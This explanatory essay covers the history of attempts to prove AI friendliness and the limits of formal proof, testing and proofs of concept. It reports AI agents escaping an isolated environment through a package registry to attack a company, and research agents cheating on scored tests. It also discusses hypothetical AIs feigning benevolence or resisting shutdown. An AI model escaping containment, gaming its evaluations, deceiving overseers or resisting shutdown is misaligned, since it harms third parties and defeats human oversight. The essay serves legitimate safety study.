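# Whether an AI system can be proved friendly, and how much assurance is enough

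## What people meant by a proof of friendliness

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, set out the idea at length in 2001, a year after he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since then, researchers have argued over whether anyone could prove that an AI is friendly, and how much assurance to ask for if nobody can. Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the grounds for that confidence. One possible ground is a formal proof, which derives an exact statement from stated axioms, with every step following a rule.

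Much of the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what Yudkowsky wanted to prove. He proposed to prove something about an AI's reasoning inside the computer, and about what would happen to its goals when it rewrote its own code. He did not propose to prove that the AI would make the world better.

### From friendly behaviour to stable motives

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, or "perhaps far beyond" that point. He meant outward behaviour, and did not want engineers to copy the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because he expected AI systems to improve themselves and such a safeguard to eventually fail.

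A sceptic of the time might describe an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story works only because the audience already knows that this is unfriendly. People make that judgement using some complicated mental machinery, and an AI that fully understood the machinery might not need a crude rule in its place.

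Nine years later, the definition had narrowed from an AI's behaviour in the world to its motives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) described Friendly AI as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". If motives are written in code, it is at least possible to state a theorem about them.

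### Why testing did not seem enough

The worry began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would then find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that such a machine might make a million changes to its code, one after another, and that none of them could be allowed to cause a catastrophe.

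That demand is hard to meet because small risks compound over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive $n$ rewrites with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a million rewrites and a one-in-a-million risk at each, that probability is about 37%. To reach 99%, the risk per rewrite has to fall to roughly one in a hundred million.

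Another weakness of tests is that the tested system may differ from the eventual system in the respect that matters. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 discussion in which Yudkowsky defended a more general version of this point against three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities; Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher; and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky accepted a thousand draws from a barrel as evidence about the next draw from the same barrel, but he did not think a superintelligence was another draw from that barrel.

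His example was an AI with a record of making people happy on 10,000 occasions. Its real goal is to produce smiles, and so far the only way to get a smile has been to make somebody happy. Then it becomes able to manufacture smiling faces directly, and it covers everything with them. The record was accurate and the AI's goal never changed, but the programmers were mistaken about what that goal was.

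Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly brittle. Steinhardt argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that failed whenever circumstances shifted would never become superintelligent. Amodei suspected that being safe and working at all might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but not that a working AI has to be safe. He saw an asymmetry between beliefs and values. An AI that believes things fall upwards soon runs into trouble, and its healthy parts can detect the fault. If a tenth of its values change, no prediction fails as a result, so its unchanged parts have no error to detect.

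This seems the stronger argument about goals, but it shows only that ordinary competence will not repair bad values. It leaves open how often training or self-modification would produce such values, and in 2013 nobody had an advanced system on which to test this.

### What the theorem would have covered

Yudkowsky gave his plainest description of the proposed proof in a comment that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reprinted. Goertzel (2010), in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, quotes him as saying that one would only try to prove things about events inside "the highly deterministic environment of a CPU", the processor of a computer. The theorem would have two linked parts:

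- The AI tries to maximise a certain goal function, given its beliefs.
- When the AI modifies itself, it preserves this whole property, this second part included.

The scheme works because the second part is self-referential. If the original AI has the property, it will only turn itself into a successor that also has it, and that successor is under the same restriction, and so on. Engineers call such a condition an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no step of the system can break it. Whether a reasoner can consistently trust a successor that reasons as it does is itself a difficult problem in logic.

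The theorem does not guarantee that the AI's plans succeed. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain the difference between aiming at a goal and achieving it. Nobody could have determined by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but they might well have found that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the weaker guarantee, about what the AI aims at, was the one worth having, because an AI whose tactic fails can correct its beliefs about the world and try again, while a mistake in rewriting itself may damage its ability to make corrections.

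They also had a reason to expect an AI to cooperate in preserving its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. They argued that an AI should protect most goals in the same way, provided that it can correctly foresee what a modification will do to it. Designers would need to do little to make the AI want to preserve its goal, but they would have to ensure that it had this foresight, which the proofs were meant to provide.

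Yudkowsky gave a reason for preferring a proof to a very careful estimate in a September 2005 mailing-list remark, which Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director from 2011 to 2015, later put in a footnote to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that even a proof doesn't give certainty, since its axioms might turn out to contradict one another. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps deserves as much trust as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". Over a million rewrites, estimates would add a new chance of error each time. Proofs would all rely on the same small set of assumptions, so the risk would not grow with the number of rewrites.

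The remark holds only if a machine checks the steps, as Yudkowsky intended. He was thinking of how engineers verify processor designs. No known algorithm could find such a proof unaided in the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate results and a program can check the rest. A person checking ten thousand steps would introduce roughly one independent chance of error per page. The length of the proof also has no bearing on whether the goal was good to begin with, and a system proved to preserve its goal would preserve a terrible one.

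By the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky was unsure how much anyone could prove even about the AI's own workings. Ideal reasoning by the rules of probability takes too much computation, so he suggested that one might prove instead that the AI approximates it and that rewrites add no further loss. "You probably can't do that either," he added. He still hoped for a proof that the AI could expect its reasoning to improve, without a new and independent chance of error at each self-modification. He estimated that about 10% of the work would go into the rule by which the AI settles what to value, and 90% into making the rest of the AI keep that rule working as it improved itself.

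### Goertzel's two kinds of friendliness

Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. He had also held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, so he was criticising former colleagues. He called an AI "internally Friendly" if it satisfied Yudkowsky's theorem and "physically Friendly" if its effects on the real world were good. He valued internal Friendliness mainly as a step towards physical Friendliness.

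Goertzel illustrated the gap with a deliberately far-fetched example, in which aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. An internally Friendly AI that passed that threshold would still get everyone on its planet killed. A proof could assume that no such aliens exist, but someone would have to state that assumption and all the more ordinary ones. Goertzel's more serious point was that mathematics applies to the world only through science, which extrapolates from a finite set of observations. He thought a design might at best be provably safe in the way that physicists of the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible, using the laws of physics as they then understood them.

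Goertzel also thought internal Friendliness might be fairly easy to prove if one gave up unlimited self-modification, and he outlined a design called GOLEM to support this. One program in GOLEM searches for better versions of the system. Another predicts where each candidate would lead, and a fixed test scores the predictor against past data. An evaluator outside the system judges how well each predicted future meets the goal, and a fixed master program installs the most promising candidate. The goal includes preserving this arrangement. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep both its structure and its goal, provided that the evaluator works as intended and nobody tampers with the hardware. He had sketched some proofs and judged the theorems "pretty weak".

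Even as a conjecture, GOLEM shows that when goal preservation becomes manageable, the difficulty moves to the evaluator. Nearly everything people care about then depends on the evaluator continuing to judge well as the world changes and the original wording of the goal goes out of date. Goertzel called this "the really hard problem".

### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel turned to the claim that had made proof seem urgent. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, IEET, carried the essay. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the view that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Unable to find a clear argument for it in print, he assembled one from things its supporters tended to believe:

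1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Past a certain level of intelligence, AI is fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", a rapid burst of self-improvement that people would have little hope of stopping.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

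Goertzel found the first of these reasonably plausible and disputed the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a great deal over history and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. On the fourth premise, he said he had no strong sense of the probability and had seen no careful argument for it.

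The fourth premise is the weak point in the argument for proof. It is the only one that uses the word "provably". The other three together make a case for extreme care over an AI's goals, but one could accept all of them and still think that some other sort of evidence would do. The 2005 remark about independent failures supplies the missing reason to require proof, and it matters most when an AI makes a great many rewrites that nobody can check. The dispute therefore depends largely on takeoff speed. If early systems arrive gradually and people can study and correct them, Goertzel's alternative is sensible: build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' assistants, study their ethics along with their abilities, and use the results to decide what to do next. If there is no such period, people will have no chance to act on those results.

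Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. He wrote that physics might change and make the proof irrelevant, which is a fair objection to a proof of physical Friendliness but not to the theorem Yudkowsky had described to him that March. His other two objections do apply to that theorem. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into an exact goal that could be used in a theorem, and he strongly suspected that any generally intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be fundamentally unpredictable. He conceded that GOLEM itself would need far too much computing power to be practical.

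### MIRI's answer in 2013

In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser described cases in which "provably secure" encryption had turned out to be breakable. He conceded that no AGI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the formal definition of friendliness might leave out something people care about and the proof might contain a mistake. He expected the definition to be harder to get right than the definitions used in computer security, since it involves a lot of philosophy and humans are "notoriously bad at philosophy". He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". At first he could not find Yudkowsky using it, but a reader then sent him some similar wording from 2008. In one passage, Yudkowsky called provably correct or "provably noncatastrophic" self-modification the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI.

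Muehlhauser gave up the idea that a proof could guarantee friendliness, but he still thought a proof was necessary. If we prove the system correct, he wrote, it might work; if we don't, "it definitely won't work". He softened this in a footnote, allowing that perhaps only the top control layer of an early AGI would need formal proofs. His post gives reasons to think that proof adds confidence, but very little support for "definitely", which rests on the view of self-improvement described above.

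### Programs that people write and networks that they train

All of this assumed that the AI would be a conventional program, like Deep Blue, in which a person has written every rule. If such a program pursues a goal, one passage of code scores outcomes and another picks the outcome with the highest score. An engineer can read both and try to prove things about them.

Engineers build a neural network differently. They write a training procedure and lay out a large web of simple arithmetical operations, governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. The procedure makes small changes to the parameters, over and over, until the outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and they are not obvious from reading the parameters. One can still prove theorems about the network's arithmetic, because the network is a definite mathematical object. But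 Yudkowsky's theorem was about the system's goal, and a neural network has no passage of code that states its goal.

Amodei observed in the 2013 conversation that nobody designs perceptual systems with safety in mind or understands exactly what they do internally, and he doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the parts. He was comfortable with a learned component that only formed beliefs by a well-understood method, much less comfortable with one that chose actions, and least comfortable if those actions included changing the AI itself. He said that the makers of an opaque system can see that it recognised the last thousand cats but cannot find the parameter that explains why. Muehlhauser thought that the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. MIRI hoped that somebody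 would take a harder route and design for safety from the start, because Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add a Friendly architecture to such a kluge once it was finished.

### From proving to halting

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had focused on the theory of idealised agents from 2013 and moved in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy programme, which by December 2020 it judged to have "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time and that governments had become more willing to listen. MIRI did not report finding that the internal theorem was impossible.

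In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They do not want humanity to wait for a literal proof that an artificial superintelligence will be good, and they think such a proof is "probably not possible even in principle". A proof about behaviour in the real world can fail because its authors were wrong about the world, as has already happened with ordinary memory chips. Even if a proof were possible, they think demanding one would probably not be worthwhile, since society is right to take justified risks. They object that the danger is far too great for proof to be the issue, and compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would be discussing the seatbelts.

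This is consistent with "it definitely won't work", because the two statements are about different proofs. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares decline to ask for a proof of good outcomes, which Yudkowsky had already disowned in 2010 and Muehlhauser in 2013. The change is that they do not mention a proof that an AI's goals survive its own rewrites, which was once a necessary condition and the centre of a research plan. They also describe a different kind of machine, a superintelligence that is "grown" and whose drives relate only loosely to what its operators intended. Their forecast of what happens if developers go ahead without a deep understanding of the system has not changed.

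In 2013 Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission on friendliness as "just go do it", but MIRI now wants governments to stop dangerous AI advances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a halt until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. MIRI had earlier made resuming conditional on humanity's "justified confidence" in its understanding, which requires assurance but doesn't mention proof. It also acknowledged in a footnote that regulators may find it difficult to tell when that condition has been met.

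## Telling a proof from a sketch, a conjecture and a proof of concept

People use the word "proof" for very different safety claims. Some are formal proofs, and others are proofs of concept, which show that something worked at least once. Other claims fall short of both, but people still mistake them for proofs. Goertzel's case for GOLEM, for example, was a conjecture supported by a few proof sketches. He stated what he believed and outlined why, with steps missing. Anyone who makes or judges a safety claim has to work out which kind it is, because that determines what evidence would overturn it.

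### Every case, or at least one

In the 17th century Marin Mersenne believed that $2^{67}-1$ was prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. In 1903 the mathematician Cole factored it into 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Because Mersenne's belief covered every possible divisor, a single one was enough to refute it. The case appears in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how often mathematicians get things wrong.

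Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply the same asymmetry to software. The symbols in their title are logicians' shorthand: Π1 marks a claim about every case, and Σ1 a claim that at least one case exists. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, has broken its safety rule within $s$ steps. Anyone can settle a single case by running the program for $s$ steps and looking. The program is safe if

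$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

which reads "for every input and every number of steps, no violation". It is unsafe if

$$\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

which reads "there is an input and a number of steps that produce a violation". One working exploit therefore proves that a program is unsafe. A passed test settles one pair of $x$ and $s$, and no finite list of passed tests covers all the other pairs.

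Kang and Kim use this to explain two events of 2026. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated environment during hacking exercises and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together weaknesses that no test had covered and escaped through the component that fetched software packages. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by another internal model, many with proofs that a computer could check. In both cases a model proposed candidates and a program checked each one. One successful candidate was enough to prove a theorem, but one was also enough to breach the environment, whose security depended on there being no working exploit.

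A long run of failed attacks looks the same whether no exploit exists or nobody has found one yet. Better testers will find more exploits, but Alan Turing's work on undecidability implies that no testing procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether an exploit exists. Checking every state of a real computer is possible in principle because its memory is finite, but it is impractical because $n$ bits of memory allow $2^n$ states. Just 300 bits, less than forty bytes, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

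Under Kang and Kim's definition of assurance, someone either has a derivation of the safety claim or is at best a "lucky guesser". That seems too strict for ordinary use, because confidence can be justified in degrees, and a clean test record justifies some. If a system failed on 0.3% of inputs, a thousand independent trials would all succeed only about 5% of the time, so a thousand successes are decent evidence that the rate is lower. This reasoning assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. An attacker looks for inputs that don't, as does a capable AI searching for a way around a restriction, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail against either of them.

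A proof of concept shows that something is possible. If researchers get a model to deceive its operator even once, they have shown that it can, and a single success in training a model to deceive less shows that such training can work under the conditions they used. Neither result covers every input, so a proof of concept is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### The kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | What it establishes | What would refute it | How it typically fails |
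|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The exact statement follows from the axioms, and a program has checked every step | A bug in the checker that let a bad step through, or a contradiction in the axioms | The statement is not what people needed, or it does not fit the real system |
| Formal proof checked by people | The same, provided that no reader missed a bad step | One step that breaks the rules, although the statement may still be true | Readers skim over the mistake |
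| Proof sketch | There is a plausible route to a proof | A gap that nobody can fill, or a counterexample | The case left out is the hard one |
| Conjecture | Somebody has stated exactly what they believe | One counterexample | The counterexample is rare, or lies where nobody has looked |
| Near-proof | A bound or an estimate holds if certain assumptions do | Evidence against one of the assumptions | Somebody measured a key number in easier conditions |
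| Proof of concept | Something is possible under the stated conditions | Evidence that the demonstration did not happen as described | People generalise from it |
| Clean test record | Every tested case passed | An error in the tests (a later failure leaves the record true but ends any hope that every case will pass) | The untested cases are different |

By these definitions, most published mathematical proofs are detailed sketches. Mathematicians leave out steps they consider routine, and expert readers agree that someone could fill them in. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes about how often those readers are mistaken. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematics, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plain wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a German collected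 edition, and she repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems.

In mathematics, false theorems seem much rarer than bad proofs of true ones. There is less reason to expect the same of safety theorems. Experienced mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are likely to be true, whereas a safety theorem is about a new system that its designer wants to be safe. Cryptography has decades of experience with theorems of this sort, and some of the errors have been in the theorems as well as the proofs.

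### A heater that must stay below its limit

A water tank with a heater and a thermostat can show what each of these claims would mean for the same system. At each step, the temperature rises by 2 degrees if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The surroundings then add or remove up to 1 degree, which engineers call a disturbance. The heater is on only when the temperature is 95 or below, and the tank must never go above 100.

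A short proof shows that it never will, using the invariant that the temperature is at most 98. Write $T$ for the temperature now, $T'$ for the temperature after the next step, and $d$ for the disturbance, which lies between −1 and 1.

1. The tank starts at 98 or below. This is an assumption about how people fill it.
2. If the heater is on, then $T$ is at most 95, so $T' = T + 2 + d \le 95 + 2 + 1 = 98$.
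3. If the heater is off, then $T' = T - 1 + d \le T - 1 + 1 = T$, and $T$ was already at most 98.

The heater is always either on or off, and in either case a step can't take the temperature from 98 or below to above 98. The tank therefore stays at or below 98, which is under the limit. The argument covers runs of every length, with no need to simulate them. The bound can't be lowered, because a tank at exactly 95 can reach 98 in one step.

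**A thousand clean runs.** Suppose an engineer has no proof but has run the tank a thousand times without trouble. Suppose also that the installer set the thermostat wrongly, so the heater stays on up to 97.1. The tank can then reach 97.1 + 2 + 1 = 100.1, but it passes 100 only if the disturbance is above 0.9 when the tank is close to 97.1. If the disturbance never exceeded 0.9 during the tests, every run would be clean, however long it lasted, and the engineer could not tell the faulty tank from a sound one by the test records.

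**A sketch.** Somebody might argue that the heater goes off above 95 and one step adds at most 3 degrees, so the temperature never passes 98. The conclusion is right, but the sketch leaves out what happens while the heater is off. Step 3 easily fills that gap for this tank. The same sketch would sound just as convincing for a better insulated tank that loses only half a degree per step with the heater off, but its conclusion would be false. If a disturbance adds 1 degree at every step, that tank warms by half a degree per step even with the heater off, so from 98 it passes 100 on the fifth step.

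An engineer who has watched the original tank for a month and never seen its temperature exceed 97.9 might conjecture that it never will. The conjecture is exact and reasonable, but wrong. The temperature can exceed 97.9 only if it is between 94.9 and 95 with the heater on and a disturbance above 0.9 follows, which could take a long time to happen.

**A near-proof.** Suppose weather records suggest that the disturbance exceeds 1 on no more than one step in ten million. A year has 525,600 one-minute steps, so the chance of even one such disturbance in a year is at most about 5%. The tank therefore stays at or below 98 all year with a probability of at least about 95%. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the one-in-ten-million figure, which is an estimate.

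A **demonstration**, such as one successful run, shows that a thermostat of this kind can keep water hot without overheating it. That would be worth knowing if anyone had doubted it, for instance because they thought the heater was too powerful to control. It gives very little evidence about how the next run will go, but a single run that reached 101 would prove that the tank can overheat.

If the surroundings add 4 degrees in one step while the heater is on at 95, the temperature becomes 95 + 2 + 4 = 101, and the tank overheats. The proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances of at most 1. A smaller error in that limit can also lead to overheating if it persists. With a disturbance of 1.5 at every step, the tank can reach 98.5 with the heater on, after which it gains half a degree per step with the heater off and passes 100 four steps later.

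### What a valid proof still depends on

Kang and Kim set out four conditions that have to hold before an accepted proof of safety makes a deployed system safe:

- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only real proofs.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules, is consistent: it does not lead to a contradiction.
- The definitions in the theorem are adequate, so that "safe" in the theorem means what people mean by it.
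- The match to the deployed system is adequate, so that the real system can do nothing that the mathematical one cannot.

The proof assumes all four without establishing any of them. The last one failed in the case of the overheating tank. MIRI's 2013 post on mathematical proofs, discussed in the previous section, uses examples from cryptography that show how the other three can fail in practice.

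Human readers check most proofs. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) presented a scheme in which several routers sign different messages in turn and produce a single short signature. The scheme's security rested on a new mathematical problem, and the paper gave a proof that solving it would take an impractical number of steps. About a year later, Hwang, Lee and Yung solved the problem almost instantly.

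Koblitz and Menezes (2010) explain in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* how Hwang, Lee and Yung solved the problem. An attacker can ask for valid answers for some messages and must then produce one for a new message. Every valid answer contains the same hidden quantity. Hwang, Lee and Yung asked for two answers and solved two simple equations to find how to combine them so that the hidden quantity appeared exactly once. The result was a valid answer for a third message. The four-page proof did not cover this attack because it had in effect assumed that attackers would only ask questions, make some hit-or-miss calculations and wait for two results to coincide.

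Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and published a replacement with a new assumption and a revised proof. MIRI's post mistakenly named another scheme in their paper, for ordered multisignatures, as the broken one. Koblitz and Menezes had made the same mistake and corrected it in August 2010.

Other published proofs have had errors too. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists ten prominent security proofs in which someone later found an error, seven of them from the proceedings of two prestigious conferences. A gap in the proof for OAEP, a standard way of preparing messages for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame hurried reviewers, who are not expected to read the appendices where authors usually put their proofs. A sound proof checker could not have accepted the four-page proof, because the theorem was false.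 Machine checking replaces trust in reviewers with trust in one piece of software, which can also have bugs. Programmers have had to fix some in Lean, a widely used proof checker.

Consistency is less of a worry, partly because mathematicians have studied the standard theories for about a century. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so any safety proof has to take the consistency of its theory on trust. But consistency is all that a safety theorem needs from the theory. Suppose a theory proved a program safe and the program was not. Some particular run would then end in a violation, and working through that run step by step would give a proof, in the same theory, that the violation happens. The theory would have proved both that the program is safe and that it isn't, which a consistent theory cannot do.

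A much more common weakness in cryptography is that the theorem assumes an unproved conjecture. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, introduced an encryption method based on the product of two large primes. He proved that anyone who could decrypt messages without the key could also find those primes, but he did not prove that finding them is hard. His theorem shows that breaking the method is hard if factoring is hard, but people left out the condition and called the method "provably secure". Koblitz and Menezes say that all security proofs for public-key cryptography are conditional in this way. An unconditional proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient method of solution.

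Rabin's method also illustrates inadequate definitions, because his definition of an attack didn't include tricking the user into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. According to MIRI, Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system is much easier to break if an attacker can do this. The theorem suggests why, since it shows how to factor $n$ using anything that decrypts, including a user who decrypts on request.

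In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that an attacker could succeed with far less help than that. He considered servers that decrypt a message and return an error if it does not have the standard format. Each reply gives the attacker one bit of information. The attacker alters an intercepted message so that it will decrypt to the original multiplied by a known number. If the server accepts the format, the result must begin with two particular bytes, which confines the original to certain ranges. The attacker uses these ranges to choose the next multiplier, and they shrink until one value is left. For a typical key of the time, this took about a million messages. An early version of SSL, which protected web connections, was vulnerable.

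Bleichenbacher supported his claim with a proof of concept. His estimate of the number of messages relied on rough assumptions about probabilities, and he wrote that "we cannot give a rigorous proof of our result". He then programmed the attack and it worked, which was enough because his claim was that an attack existed.

The heater theorem has a problem with definitions too. It doesn't require the heater ever to come on, so a tank of cold water satisfies it. If the owner wanted hot water, the theorem was about the wrong property, or only part of the right one.

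A security proof may not match the deployed system, as happened with Bluetooth. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an $x$ and a $y$ coordinate, and use them to compute a shared secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. In his version of the protocol, the devices computed the six digits from the whole points, but real devices used only the $x$ coordinates. Koblitz and Menezes recount that Biham and Neumann exploited this difference nine years later by intercepting the exchange and changing both $y$ coordinates to zero. The six-digit numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with the key zero, which the attacker also knew. The attack worked on every implementation of Bluetooth.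 In Lindell's version, the owner would almost certainly have seen two different numbers.

The July escape from OpenAI's environment was similar, except that OpenAI had tests but no proof. The testers treated the package registry as a way to fetch software, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a formal proof based on the testers' assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

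Better proof checkers cannot establish whether the definitions are right or whether the model matches the real system, because both questions require judgements about what people want and what exists. Besides the ten flawed proofs, Koblitz and Menezes list thirteen types of protocol that researchers claimed were provably secure, but whose security models others later faulted. These lists are critics' collections of failures and do not show how common such failures are, but they suggest that a large part of the problem would remain even if every error of logic were eliminated.

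Proofs are still useful. Koblitz and Menezes say that a proof rules out certain kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. Kang and Kim add that many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, which improve as people study them. But engineers have to check each time whether the proof matches the deployed system.

### A proof of concept on ten measurable failures

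*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a substantial proof of concept. The researchers tested whether AI agents could do a piece of alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that reduce a particular fault in a small open model without making it noticeably less capable.

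Each of the ten faults had public tests. The faults included deception (saying under pressure something the model knows is false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The target models had between about 2 and 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt and shared their results.

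The scoring made it hard to succeed by accident. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve the score on any one of them. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know there was another, held-out test.

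For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on the held-out test. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models treated with these methods did better than the untreated model for almost every fault and conversation length. The variety of tests seems to have been important, because agents that worked against only one test found methods that did not generalise.

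Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck.

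They also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released model, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results show that several things are possible that would have been conjecture a few years earlier. AI agents can find training methods that reduce faults people know how to measure, and the improvement can carry over to new tests and larger models. At least once, a model has done this for a slightly more capable one.

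The study does not establish that any of the treated models is safe, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does. In single runs on sycophancy, for instance, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the measured fault remained. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model passed a finite set of tests. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

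Cheating raises the same difficulty. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some had built training data that imitated a test or had disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The 39 cases prove that such agents sometimes cheat, but the lack of flags on the other attempts cannot prove that no cheating went undetected. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

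The largest gap is faults that nobody has a test for. Some may be new in the most capable models, and others may have been too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. The agents improve a model by raising its test score, so they can't work on these faults. Harder faults may appear only during tasks that last for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research of this kind could fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

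## Choosing a property that can be stated and proved

A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has written an exact definition of friendliness that other researchers accept. Researchers have instead chosen narrower properties and proved theorems about idealised agents that have them. These are mathematical decision-makers with stated goals, used in place of real AI systems.

### Why friendliness resists definition

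A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do. A specification of friendliness would have to classify every outcome a very capable AI could bring about as acceptable or unacceptable, including outcomes nobody has imagined. A proposed definition is therefore wrong if it allows even one outcome that people find appalling.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a deliberately simple example. Programmers tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to learn what satisfies them. If it does something alarming, they expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. But this AI has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

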